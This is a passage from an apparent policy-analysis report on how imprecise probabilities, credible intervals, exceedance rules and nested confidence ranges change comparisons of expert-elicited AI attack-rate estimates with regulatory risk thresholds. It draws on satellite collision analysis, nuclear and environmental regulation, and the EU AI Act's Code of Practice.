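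The method compares whole policies for the coin example. One policy is to buy the ticket whichever side shows. If a member of the set gives the claim probability x, the cases where the claim shows contribute 5x − 2 dollars to the expected gain and the cases where the denial shows contribute 3 − 5x, so the total is 1 dollar for every x. Refusing only when the claim shows would leave 3 − 5x, which is −2 dollars at worst. Someone who sees the claim therefore still buys the ticket, and looking at the coin does no harm.

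The drawback of this solution is that the choice depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Elga's objection about Sally applies again, because she cares only about what she can still win or lose. Aryal and colleagues built a proof of concept for simple decision problems. Their program had a lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) than standard learning programs in a test where no one could assign probabilities to the possible environments. The test shows that the update can run on a computer, but it gives little evidence about whether a panel of experts should use it.

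### Beliefs that never narrow

A belief that covers the whole range from 0 to 1 may also fail to narrow, however much evidence arrives, a problem philosophers call inertia. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the same number, whatever the starting odds. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false turns odds of 1 to 1 into 20 to 1. It also turns 1 to 20 into 1 to 1, and 1 to 20 million into 1 to a million. The starting range includes all of these odds, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1 can still be reached from some starting point, so the range stays the same.

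Inertia disappears if experts can rule out the extremes. The same evidence narrows a range of 10–80% to 69–99%, but it only narrows a range of 0.1–99.9% to between 2% and almost 100%. Wider starting ranges take more evidence to narrow, and several of the climate scientists' intervals covered nearly the whole scale.

Walley proposed a different solution for rates, such as the yearly frequency of an attack. His model starts with complete ignorance but limits the weight of any starting opinion to s, often 1 or 2. After k events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). With no trials, the range is 0 to 100%. After ten trials without an event, with s = 2, it is 0 to 17%.

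Another method drops the hypotheses that explain the evidence badly. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) use it in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* to measure how unsure a machine-learning system should be about a prediction. They divide the likelihood of the observed data under each hypothesis by the likelihood under the best one, and keep every hypothesis whose ratio is at least α. The resulting set is wide where the system has seen few similar examples and narrows as it sees more.

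The same calculation works for a rate. If there have been no attacks in n years, the best-fitting yearly probability is zero, and another value r stays in the set if (1 − r)ⁿ is at least α. With α at 5%, the upper limit on r is roughly 3/n.

If we started from complete ignorance, the upper limit would fall below the running example's threshold of 2 in 10,000 after about 10,000 years without an attack with Walley's model, and after about 15,000 years with the likelihood method. Waiting for attacks therefore can't replace expert judgement. Tests of single steps can provide evidence much faster. For example, if 1,000 realistic attempts at step one all failed, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 0.3%.

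Both methods avoid inertia by adding a number, s or α, that the analyst has to choose. The number is easier to defend than a full probability distribution because it can stay the same across many problems, but the evidence doesn't determine it.

### Why intervals are hard to score

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for a forecast q is (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60% expects the lowest penalty, 0.24, from reporting 60%, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

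Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no continuous scoring rule with ordinary numerical scores is strictly proper for forecasts of a lower and an upper probability.

The Brier rule helps to show why. A forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. Suppose a second forecaster thinks the chance is between 50% and 70%, and the organisers need to choose two penalties for that interval. There are three kinds of choice:

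- If the penalties are also 0.16 and 0.36, the interval forecaster loses nothing by reporting 60%.
- If they are slightly higher, such as 0.17 and 0.37, reporting 60% is better whatever the weather.
- If they are slightly lower, such as 0.15 and 0.35, someone who believes exactly 60% does better by pretending to have an interval.

Any other pair of penalties has one of these problems, though the single forecast involved may not be 60%. An organiser who gives point forecasters a reason to report honestly therefore cannot also give interval forecasters a reason to report their intervals.

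In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce can't keep both his view that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth and his view that rational beliefs can be imprecise. The theorem also implies that a panel given ordinary accuracy scores has an incentive to turn its ranges into single numbers, which encourages false precision.

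### A way to reward honest intervals

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, get round the impossibility by bringing in the person who will use the forecast. They first confirm the earlier result for a forecaster working alone. If a truthful report must be at least as good as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set, the scoring rule has to give all forecasts the same score. The forecaster cannot rank two reports when some probabilities in the set favour one and some favour the other.

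In one scheme, the decision-maker says how they will combine the probabilities in the set, for example by averaging, and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the benefit from the resulting decision. The forecaster uses the same method to compare possible reports. An honest report then does at least as well as any other, but another report can do equally well. For example, if the forecaster knows that the decision-maker will take the midpoint, reporting 60% leads to the same decision and payment as reporting 50% to 70%.

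The decision-maker can fix this by choosing the method at random after receiving the report, so the expert doesn't know it in advance. They first announce a probability distribution over methods, each giving different weights to the ends of the set. Reporting 60% now loses money on average, because the decision-maker might put all the weight on the 70% end. Singh and colleagues prove that this makes honesty strictly best if every possible weighting has a chance of being chosen.

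The proof assumes that the forecaster judges their own prospects using the decision-maker's method of weighing the set. It also assumes that the decision-maker has a unique best action for every probability, and it identifies the forecaster's set from those actions. The second assumption suits decisions with finely graded options, such as how much to spend on a safeguard. With only two options, such as releasing an AI system or not, many different sets would lead to the same actions.

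The incentive can also be very weak. Suppose the decision-maker uses the Brier rule and picks every weighting with equal probability. A forecaster who believes 50% to 70% but reports 60% adds 0.0033 to an expected penalty of about 0.237. For a panel that believes 2.7 to 19 in 10,000 and reports the midpoint, the extra penalty is about 0.0000002. Few experts would take more care over their intervals to avoid so small a penalty, and organisers could apply it only if they could observe whether the event happened.

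### What organisers can check

Organisers can score a credible interval much more easily than a set of probabilities if the true value eventually becomes known. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, an online post, describes a rule whose penalty for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it.

The multiplier of 20 means that experts minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly. Lowering the bottom of the interval by one percentage point adds one point for width but cuts the penalty by 20 points if the true value lies below the old limit, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same holds at the top, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. If the true success rate of an attack step is 10%, an expert who gave 20% to 60%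 has a penalty of 40 + 20 × 10, or 240, while an expert who gave 5% to 65% has a penalty of 60.

This works for success rates that a trial can measure, as in the laboratory study of novices. When a set of probabilities describes a single event, there is no true value to compare with the ends of the range.

Organisers can still check such ranges in bulk. If an expert says 1% to 5% for each of 200 unrelated events, about 2 to 10 of them should happen. If 30 happen, the expert's ranges were too low. But an expert who always answers 0% to 100% will pass every such check, so organisers also have to consider how wide the ranges are. They have to judge how much width to accept in exchange for fewer misses, based on how they will use the forecasts.

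A sensible compromise is to test experts' credible intervals for measurable quantities before asking them for sets of probabilities about unprecedented harms. Good results would show that an expert can judge the limits of their knowledge in one field, but not that their upper probability for a new kind of attack is right.

### Nested ranges and the size of the stakes

A single range also has to serve very different decisions, and one wide enough for a major decision may be useless for a minor one. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), Brian Hill proposed representing beliefs by several nested sets of probabilities. The narrowest set contains the probabilities a person would rely on when little is at stake. Wider sets leave out less, so the person can be more confident in them. The higher the stakes, the wider the set the person should use, and how quickly it widens depends on their caution.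 They then apply a rule, such as worst-case expected value, to that set.

Confidence here only ranks the sets, so high confidence in a set does not mean there is, say, a 90% chance that it contains the true probability. If confidence did measure that chance, the nested sets would amount to a distribution over the probability, and only the mean of that distribution would matter for a single decision.

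Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill applied the idea to climate policy in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (2017). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, often attaches both a likelihood and a level of confidence to a finding. In its 2013 report, it judged with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) cause eventual warming of between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. It judged warming above 6 °C "very unlikely" (at most 10%), but with only medium confidence.

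On Hill's approach, someone making a modest decision can use both statements and put the chance of warming above 6 °C at no more than 10%. Someone making a major decision has the same scientific findings but uses only the high-confidence statement. That statement allows up to a 34% chance of warming outside the range from 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C, so the chance of warming above 6 °C could be as high as 34%.

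The running example shows how this could change decisions about AI. Suppose the panel has medium confidence that the correlation between the factors is at most 0.25, and high confidence only that it is at most 1. The expected rate of successful attacks is then 2.7 to 4.3 per 10,000 years at medium confidence and 2.7 to 19 at high confidence. The developer faces two decisions, and the attack rate is the same in both.

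| | Small pilot | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful attack | 10 million dollars | 10 billion dollars |
| Yearly cost of a safeguard | 5,000 dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Range used | 2.7 to 4.3 in 10,000 | 2.7 to 19 in 10,000 |
| Highest expected loss per year | 4,300 dollars | 19 million dollars |
| Worst-case choice | Don't buy | Buy |

In both cases, the safeguard pays for itself if the rate is above 5 in 10,000. A developer who used a single probability and valued money in proportion to its amount would therefore buy both safeguards or neither. With nested ranges, the developer can be more cautious about the release without assuming the worst about every pilot.

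The approach also lets experts decide which probabilities belong at each level of confidence, while a regulator or developer decides how much confidence a decision needs. With a single cautious range, the experts have to guess how cautious the reader wants them to be. However, experts may find it hard to say what separates medium from high confidence, and the extra ranges are no easier to score than a single one. Löhr and colleagues' sets are also nested, because lowering α admits more hypotheses, but their method needs data that are missing for most AI harms.

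Hill's approach is also open to a version of Elga's problem. A thousand pilots, each with a potential loss of 10 million dollars, expose society to the same total loss as the public release. A developer that judges each pilot separately will see small stakes every time and never buy a safeguard, even though the pilots together put 10 billion dollars at stake and the wider range would apply. A regulator who adopted nested ranges would therefore need to set the stakes by total exposure before the developer divided its plans into smaller decisions.

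## How each format changes the comparison with a risk threshold

The threshold in the running example is 2 successful attacks in 10,000 years. An analyst could compare it with different figures from the same expert judgements, some below the threshold and others above it.

### One panel, several verdicts

The table gives rates per 10,000 years, so the threshold is 2. The last column shows how much a safeguard would have to cut the attack rate to bring the figure, or the whole range, down to the threshold. This assumes the safeguard lowers every possible value of the rate by the same proportion.

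| What the analyst reports | Attacks per 10,000 years | Verdict | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the modes | 0.14 | Pass | None |
| Median | 1 | Pass | None |
| Mean | 2.7 | Fail | 25% |
| 95th percentile | 10 | Fail | 80% |
| 90% credible interval | 0.1 to 10 | None: the range straddles the threshold | 80% |
| Ends of the 90% ranges, multiplied | 0.019 to 54 | None: the range straddles the threshold | 96% |
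| Lower and upper probability, correlation unknown | 2.7 to 19 | Fail | 89% |

The highest single figure is about 70 times the lowest. A regulator who sets a limit without saying which figure must meet it therefore leaves most of the decision to the analyst. Depending on which figure the analyst chooses, the developer needs no safeguard, one that stops a quarter of attacks, or one that stops four-fifths of them.

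A range can be enough to show whether a system meets a risk threshold. The panel's lower and upper probabilities are both above the threshold of 2, so the system fails whatever the correlation between the factors.

### Exceedance rules

The exceedance probability is the probability that the true rate lies above the threshold. On the logarithmic scale, the threshold is ln 2 / 1.4 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations above the median. A normal curve has 31% of its probability beyond that point, so the panel gives a 31% chance that the system exceeds the threshold.

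To turn that number into a pass or fail, someone has to set a tolerance, the highest exceedance probability that the regulator will accept. A tolerance of 50% requires the median to be below the threshold, and the system passes. A tolerance of 5% requires the 95th percentile to be below the threshold, and the system fails. Choosing between the median and the 95th percentile therefore means choosing how sure the regulator wants to be that the risk is below the threshold.

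Exceedance rules make sense for a rate, such as successful attacks per year, because the rate has a true value that could be above or below the limit. They make little sense for a one-off catastrophe, because its probability is only a degree of belief.

An exceedance probability also doesn't show how far above the threshold the rate might be. Conditional value-at-risk does, by averaging the worst outcomes beyond a chosen percentile. Löhr and colleagues use it in their work on machine learning. In the running example, the average rate within the top 5% of the curve is about 21 in 10,000, and that 5% accounts for 40% of the mean.

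### What a wider curve does to each figure

The standard deviation of the logarithm of the attack rate is 1.4. If a less certain panel doubled it to 2.8, each factor's 95th percentile would be about 14 times its median instead of 3.78 times. The effect on the comparison with the threshold depends on what stays fixed as the distribution widens.

| Attacks per 10,000 years | Original curve | Twice the spread, same mean | Twice the spread, same median |
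|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Average of the top 5% | 21 | 47 | 880 |
| Exceedance probability | 31% | 10% | 40% |

If the median stays the same, the other measures of risk rise. The mean reaches about 5 in 1,000 and the 95th percentile 1 in 100. Nearly a third of the mean comes from rates above one successful attack a year, which the panel would probably reject, so a careful analyst would cut the curve off at an upper limit.

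If the curve widens but its mean stays the same, the exceedance probability falls from 31% to about 10% and the 95th percentile falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 5 in 10,000, so the less certain panel looks safer. Widening adds a thin tail of very high rates, and the rest of the curve has to move down to keep the mean the same. The median falls 19-fold, which leaves most of the probability far below the threshold.

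With the mean held at 2.7 in 10,000, the 95th percentile of a lognormal curve drops below the threshold once the spread reaches about 3.5. At that spread, the upper end of the 90% credible interval is almost 90,000 times the lower end. A panel that knew almost nothing would therefore pass a 5% exceedance rule, while one that was certain the rate was 2.7 in 10,000 would fail it.

Experts who lose confidence in their evidence probably widen their ranges around the same central figure, so the median is more likely to stay fixed than the mean. A fixed mean is more like a different kind of doubt, where someone argues that an attack almost certainly wouldn't work but can't exclude a small chance that it would work very often.

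### How an estimator could exploit the rule

The people who produce a risk estimate often have a stake in how it compares with the threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a threshold set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty in the estimate lets it do so with "an added veneer of plausibility".

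In the running example, each rule has its own weak point:

- Under a rule on the mean, the estimator gains by narrowing the ranges. If each factor's 95th percentile were 3 times its median instead of 3.78 times, the mean would be 1.95 in 10,000 and the system would pass. That means changing the upper figures from 0.378 to 0.3 attempts a year, and from 7.56% to 6% and 18.9% to 15% for the two steps. No median changes.
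- Under a 5% exceedance rule, the estimator gains by putting the danger where the rule does not look. Suppose the report gives a 96% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 4% chance that it is 1 in 100. The system passes, although the mean is 5 in 10,000.
- Under a rule on the median, the same trick works with any probability up to just under one half.
- Under a rule on the product of the modes, splitting the attack into more steps lowers the figure, as an earlier section showed.

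None of this requires dishonesty, because overconfident experts narrow their ranges without meaning to.

The average of the top 5% is harder to manipulate by hiding danger in the tail, because it includes everything in the tail and rises when the curve widens at a fixed mean. But narrow ranges still lower it, and it depends on the part of the curve that experts know least about.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, require outside assessors, or split a risk into separate events and give each to a different assessor. Someone who judges only one step of an attack can't easily steer the overall estimate. But the analyst who combines the answers could still influence it by choosing the shape of the distributions, the correlation between the factors, or the summary statistic. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set those choices in advance along with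 the threshold.

### Satellites and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators have faced a similar problem, and theirs is more troubling because poorer data can make a dangerous encounter look safe even when no one manipulates anything.

When two objects in orbit are due to pass close together, analysts estimate the distance between them at the closest point and how uncertain that estimate is. They then calculate the probability of a collision, which happens if the true distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius, R. In the simplest version, the possible positions of one object relative to the other form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on the best estimate, with standard deviation S in each direction. The collision probability is the share of the cloud that lies within a circle of radius R around the other object.

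If the best estimate is a near miss, adding some uncertainty raises the collision probability, because part of the probability cloud spreads into the collision circle. Adding more eventually lowers it, because the cloud spreads so widely that little of it remains in the circle. Engineers call this decrease probability dilution.

The highest collision probability that the calculation can give, when the best estimate is a direct hit, is:

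1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

If S is ten times R, this is 0.5%. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that the analyst will then always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Ratios above ten are normal because satellites are metres across and the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres.

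Even a low threshold fails when S is large enough relative to R. A team at NASA treated a probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often that rule would flag two objects heading for a direct collision. It would flag them 91.2% of the time if S were ten times R and 64.8% of the time if S were 20 times R. Above about 34 times R it would never flag them, because no possible measurement would give a high enough probability. With the threshold of 1 in 10,000 that operators typically use for moving a satellite, the same formula gives a limit of about 71 times R.

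The false confidence theorem generalises the problem. It applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary, smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Whatever the quantity's true value, and for any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a false claim to which the method will almost always give at least that much confidence.

The proof uses a small interval around the true value. If the interval is small enough, the method gives it very little probability, and must therefore give nearly all its probability to the false claim that the true value lies outside it. More data does not remove the problem, because a smaller interval produces the same result.

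Balch and colleagues trace this to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1, which Chau and colleagues also object to. Under this rule, when poor data lower the probability of a collision, the probability of a safe pass rises by the same amount. Balch and colleagues propose that a method should have a probability of at most α of giving a false claim confidence of 1 − α or more. Confidence regions (ranges that contain the true value in a stated share of repeated measurements) meet this test if the analyst leaves belief uncommitted when the data do not settle the question.

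### How far the result carries over to elicited risks

Most statisticians did not take the theorem very seriously, partly because the false claims in its proof look contrived, such as the claim that a value lies outside a tiny interval that happens to surround the truth. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, accepts that the theorem proves only that affected claims exist, and asks which ones they are. For normally distributed data and no prior information, he shows that a claim is vulnerable if it covers everything outside a convex region. "These satellites will not collide" is one such claim, because the positions that lead to a collision form a disc. Claims that a quantity lies on one side of a straight boundary are safe.

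In the running example, dilution occurs only if the median falls as the curve widens, as in the fixed-mean case. The logarithm of the attack rate is the sum of the logarithms of three factors, so the claim that the rate is below 2 in 10,000 places those logarithms on one side of a flat boundary. The dangerous region is everything above the threshold, so it has no outer edge for a widening curve to spread past. With the median fixed at 1 in 10,000, greater uncertainty raises the probability of exceeding the threshold towards 50% and never lowers it.

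The error can also be misplaced confidence that the system is over the limit, rather than that it is safe. Martin's result implies this when an attacker has several routes and their rates add up, because the combinations of factors that keep the total under the limit then form a convex region on the logarithmic scale.

A scenario in which many particular things must all happen is a closer parallel to the satellites. Someone who knows nothing about ten necessary steps and answers 50% for each gives the whole scenario a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The number is low because the scenario is specific, even though the person has no evidence that any step is hard. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, describe the same effect with two cars in a large car park. If you know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably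 not side by side, but you have no evidence that they are far apart.

The parallel is limited because the theorem is about measurements with random errors of a known size, which let a statistician calculate how often a method would mislead. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) did this by simulating 100,000 measurements at each level of noise for two satellites that would only just collide. As the noise grew, the usual calculation gave more and more confidence in a miss. The paper's alternative, built to have the right error rate, gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the measurements. Nobody can do this for an expert panel's estimates, because their error distribution is unknown. A developer could, however, use such methods for a single step that testers can attempt many times.

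The other difference is that experts have relevant knowledge before they see any data. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, show that the standard satellite calculation treats every position in the plane as equally plausible beforehand, which amounts to a belief that the second object will pass infinitely far away. They regard dilution as the ordinary behaviour of a biased estimate, not a paradox of probability. An expert who gives an attack a low probability may have good reasons, such as a record of similar attacks that failed.

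However, a well-founded belief does not guarantee a low error rate. Morris, Hejduk and Newman make this point in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, which discusses adding up collision probabilities over a satellite's lifetime. The total for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024 was about 1.2%, which they say may be defensible as a belief but may not match how often such a telescope would be hit. Similarly, a regulator who approves every AI system with an elicited risk below 2 in 10,000 cannot infer how many of the approved systems exceed that limit.

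Expert-elicited probabilities of AI harm can be used the way satellite operators use collision probabilities. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced analysts treat a high collision probability as a sign of danger but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety. An expert panel's judgement that an AI system falls below the risk threshold is more convincing if the panel would have put a dangerous system above it. The organisers could check this by asking the same panel the same questions about a scenario that specialists already agree is dangerous.

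### When a range straddles the threshold

Both 90% ranges in the running example include the threshold, so the rule has to cover this case. The options are to act on the upper end of the range, gather evidence or apply a second criterion.

#### Acting on the upper end

Satellite operators who follow Balch and colleagues would draw a region around each object that contains its true position with 99.9% confidence, and move the satellite whenever the two regions come within the objects' combined radius of each other. If the errors follow the assumed bell curve, at most 0.227% of encounters would end in a collision over the long run. Operators would move the satellite even when a collision is unlikely, because the data have not ruled it out.

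The equivalent rule for an AI system requires the top of the range to be below the threshold, much like the worst-case rule from the previous section. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how the analyst built the range. Suppose a safeguard cut the attack rate tenfold. The simulated 90% interval would end at 1 in 10,000 and pass, while the multiplied range, built from the same judgements, would end at 5.4 in 10,000 and fail.

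The rule also gives experts a reason to understate their uncertainty, because a panel that reports a wider range faces a stricter test.

#### Gathering evidence

When operators find a possible collision several days ahead, they usually collect more tracking data before deciding. In the running example, suppose testers made 1,000 realistic attempts at step one and about 20 succeeded. The panel could then treat that step's success rate as 2%, which was the panel's median estimate. The mean for the whole scenario would fall from 2.7 to 1.9 in 10,000, just below the threshold. The 95th percentile would still be above it, at 6.6 in 10,000, and the multiplied range would still include the threshold.

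If testers gathered evidence only on step one, they would need about 1,070 attempts without a success to bring the top of the multiplied range below the threshold. If the panel's median is right, about 21 of those attempts would succeed. More evidence therefore settles the comparison with the threshold much sooner under some rules than under others.

More evidence might not lower the mean. The panel gives a 52% chance that a study revealing the true success rate of step one would bring the mean below the threshold. Otherwise, the mean would stay above it, sometimes by a lot. Averaged over the study's possible results, the mean remains 2.7 in 10,000.

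A satellite operator has to decide before a possible collision, but an AI developer often has no such deadline, so the rule must specify what applies while the study runs. Keeping the system in use during the study amounts to a pass, while delaying its release amounts to a fail and gives the developer a strong reason to pay for a fast study.

#### Using a second criterion

Koessler and colleagues describe how several industries use two thresholds. Above the higher one, the activity can't go ahead. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues also suggest milder consequences for crossing an AI risk threshold, such as notifying the company's board or the regulator, or having outsiders do an extra round of testing.

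Suppose the regulator in the running example kept the threshold of 2 in 10,000 and added a higher one of 20 in 10,000. The 95th percentile, 10 in 10,000, would fall between them, so the developer could go ahead after taking every reasonable precaution. The top of the multiplied range, 54 in 10,000, would exceed both thresholds, so on that figure the regulator would still block the system.

The second criterion could also be an exceedance probability. If the panel can't say how strongly the factors are correlated, the exceedance probability is between 31% for independent factors and 39% for fully dependent ones. The correlation then affects the decision only if the regulator's tolerance is between 31% and 39%. A regulator who accepted a 20% chance of exceeding the limit would fail the system whatever the correlation, and one who accepted 50% would pass it. The interval for the rate itself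 is far wider, but the regulator only needs to know whether the rate is probably under the limit.

Rules on both the mean and the tail would catch an estimator who hides danger in the top few per cent of a distribution, but not one who narrows every range, because that lowers both the mean and the tail figure.

### Paralysis and over-caution

Critics of ranges argue that for a new kind of harm, almost every honest range will include the threshold, so the regulator can't tell whether the risk is above or below it. They also argue that a regulator who gets around this by acting on the upper end of the range will block nearly everything.

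Critics are right that a range can paralyse a regulator when the report gives no rule for deciding with it. Hejduk and Snow (2024) make a similar complaint in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, that many proposed alternatives to the collision probability present the theory but leave out the practical questions. But a single number avoids the paralysis only because someone chose to report the mode, the median or the mean, and in the running example that choice determined whether the risk exceeded the threshold. When a range straddles the threshold, the regulator at least has to choose openly.

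Analysts can also avoid some of the indecision when they have grounds for treating the factors as independent, because they then do not need the much wider multiplied range.

The more serious objection to Balch's rule is that it is too cautious. NASA's analysts try to improve safety without putting an "undue burden" on space missions. Moving a satellite can jam a thruster or interrupt its scientific work, and Hejduk and colleagues found that acting on diluted probabilities would add considerably to operators' workload. They conclude that operators should treat a diluted probability like any other. They assume that the objects will miss and require evidence to justify a manoeuvre, whereas Balch's rule assumes a collision until the data rule it out.

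AI regulators face the same choice about the burden of proof. Satellite operators handle a stream of close passes, nearly all harmless, so a cautious rule burdens them slightly but often. An AI developer, by contrast, makes a few release decisions a year, and each is expensive to delay. But Koessler and colleagues argue for a larger margin of safety when the harm would be greater and harder to reverse. That favours comparing the threshold with the upper end of the estimated range for a pandemic, and with a central figure for losses that insurance could cover.

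Applying the threshold to the 95th percentile can also allow for the same uncertainty twice, if the regulator already set the threshold low because estimates are uncertain. With the spread in the running example, requiring the 95th percentile to be below 2 in 10,000 is the same as requiring the mean to be below about 0.5 in 10,000, which is nearly four times as strict as applying the 2 in 10,000 limit to the mean. Neither limit is wrong in itself, but whoever sets the threshold needs to know which figure it will be compared with.

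## What regulators and AI developers ask for and publish

Regulators in older industries have had to decide which figure to compare with a limit and how much uncertainty to allow for. US nuclear regulators use the mean, and US environmental regulators often use an upper percentile. The EU accepts risk estimates in almost any format from AI companies, which mostly publish verbal ratings and descriptions of dangerous abilities.

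### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was, but had few accidents to count. Earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, supported a new study but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke accidents into chains of component failures, estimated the probability of each failure and combined them.

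The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Critics attacked its comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, calculations and lack of peer review. A group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis then reviewed it for the NRC.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But they thought the error bounds around the estimates were in general "greatly understated", according to an NRC summary. Lewis took a similar position on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He commended the method and fully agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the findings might be right but impossible to check.

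Reviewers can tell from sparse data or disputed calculations that a range is too narrow, but not whether the central estimate should go up or down.

Science Applications, Inc. did suggest which way the study erred, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which compared the Lewis review with two by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The firm concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were 13 times too small. At worst, it concluded, the study had understated the risk by a factor of less than four. If the curves were roughly lognormal, the median must have been more than 12 times too high, because a wider range with the same median would have a higher mean.

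If the 90% interval in the running example were also 13 times too narrow but the median were correct, the mean would be about 11 in 10,000 instead of 2.7 in 10,000.

After the review, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the numerical estimate of overall accident risk reliable. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the statement. The NRC still uses the study's method, however.

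### Means for reactors, upper percentiles for pollution

The owner of a US nuclear plant can support a request to change the plant's licence with a probabilistic risk assessment. Under the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3* (2018), analysts mainly use the mean for comparison with the numerical guidelines. The NRC also expects them to examine the uncertainty and explain how it affects the comparison, and it gives detailed advice in *NUREG-1855, Revision 1*.

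An NRC document on the same subject divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Each has a counterpart in the running example.

- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the values of the inputs, such as the number of attempts per year. The panel's three curves express it.
- **Model uncertainty** concerns how the analyst represents the system. The panel doesn't know how strongly the factors are correlated, and the mean could be anywhere from 2.7 to 19 in 10,000 as a result.
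- **Completeness uncertainty** concerns what the analyst left out, such as the easier route that would raise the mean to 7.7 in 10,000 if the panel thought it had a 5% chance of existing.

The mean often reflects only the first type, so someone has to judge separately whether the other two could change the verdict.

EPRI's companion guidance for plant owners includes advice on when point estimates are unsuitable, such as when the same uncertain failure rate applies to two components. Suppose the chance that a type of pump fails on demand is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, and an accident requires two of these pumps to fail. Squaring the mean rate of 1% gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. The correct figure is the mean of the two squared rates, 1.8 in 10,000, because both pumps have the high rate or neither does.

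The US Environmental Protection Agency generally bases its decisions about contaminated sites on the "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure it could reasonably expect at the site. When analysts calculate a full distribution, they usually look for this figure between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, often starting at the 95th.

That distribution mainly describes differences between people. Some residents drink more of the local water than others, or live near the site for longer, and using the 95th percentile protects people with unusually high exposure. The running example has one unknown attack rate, and the 95th percentile shows how high it could plausibly be. An AI regulator who adopted the 95th percentile would need a different justification, such as wanting to be 95% sure that the rate is below the limit.

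Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. These limits are a factor of 100 apart, so a 90% interval as wide as the running example's, which also spans a factor of 100, could only just fit between them.

### What the EU accepts as an estimate

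The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Signing a voluntary code can help companies show that they comply, but does not prove it.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express the estimate as "a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats", and it can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code gives three examples:

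- a verbal score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a verbal matrix, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact
- a numerical matrix, which combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros

In the running example, a company could therefore report "unlikely", a range from 0.001% to 0.1% a year, or the whole curve. The Code does not specify whether a range of percentages should be a credible interval, the spread between experts or strict limits. It also does not favour any summary of a distribution, such as the mean. Regulators may be unable to compare reports from different companies.

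The estimate also does not have to determine whether a company releases a model. For each systemic risk, companies must normally define tiers of model capability, including at least one higher than any the model has reached. Risk estimates are an optional part of a tier's definition. Companies must then explain why staying within these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

Companies must also include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". It has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

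- in the source of the risk, for example because the model may improve after the assessment
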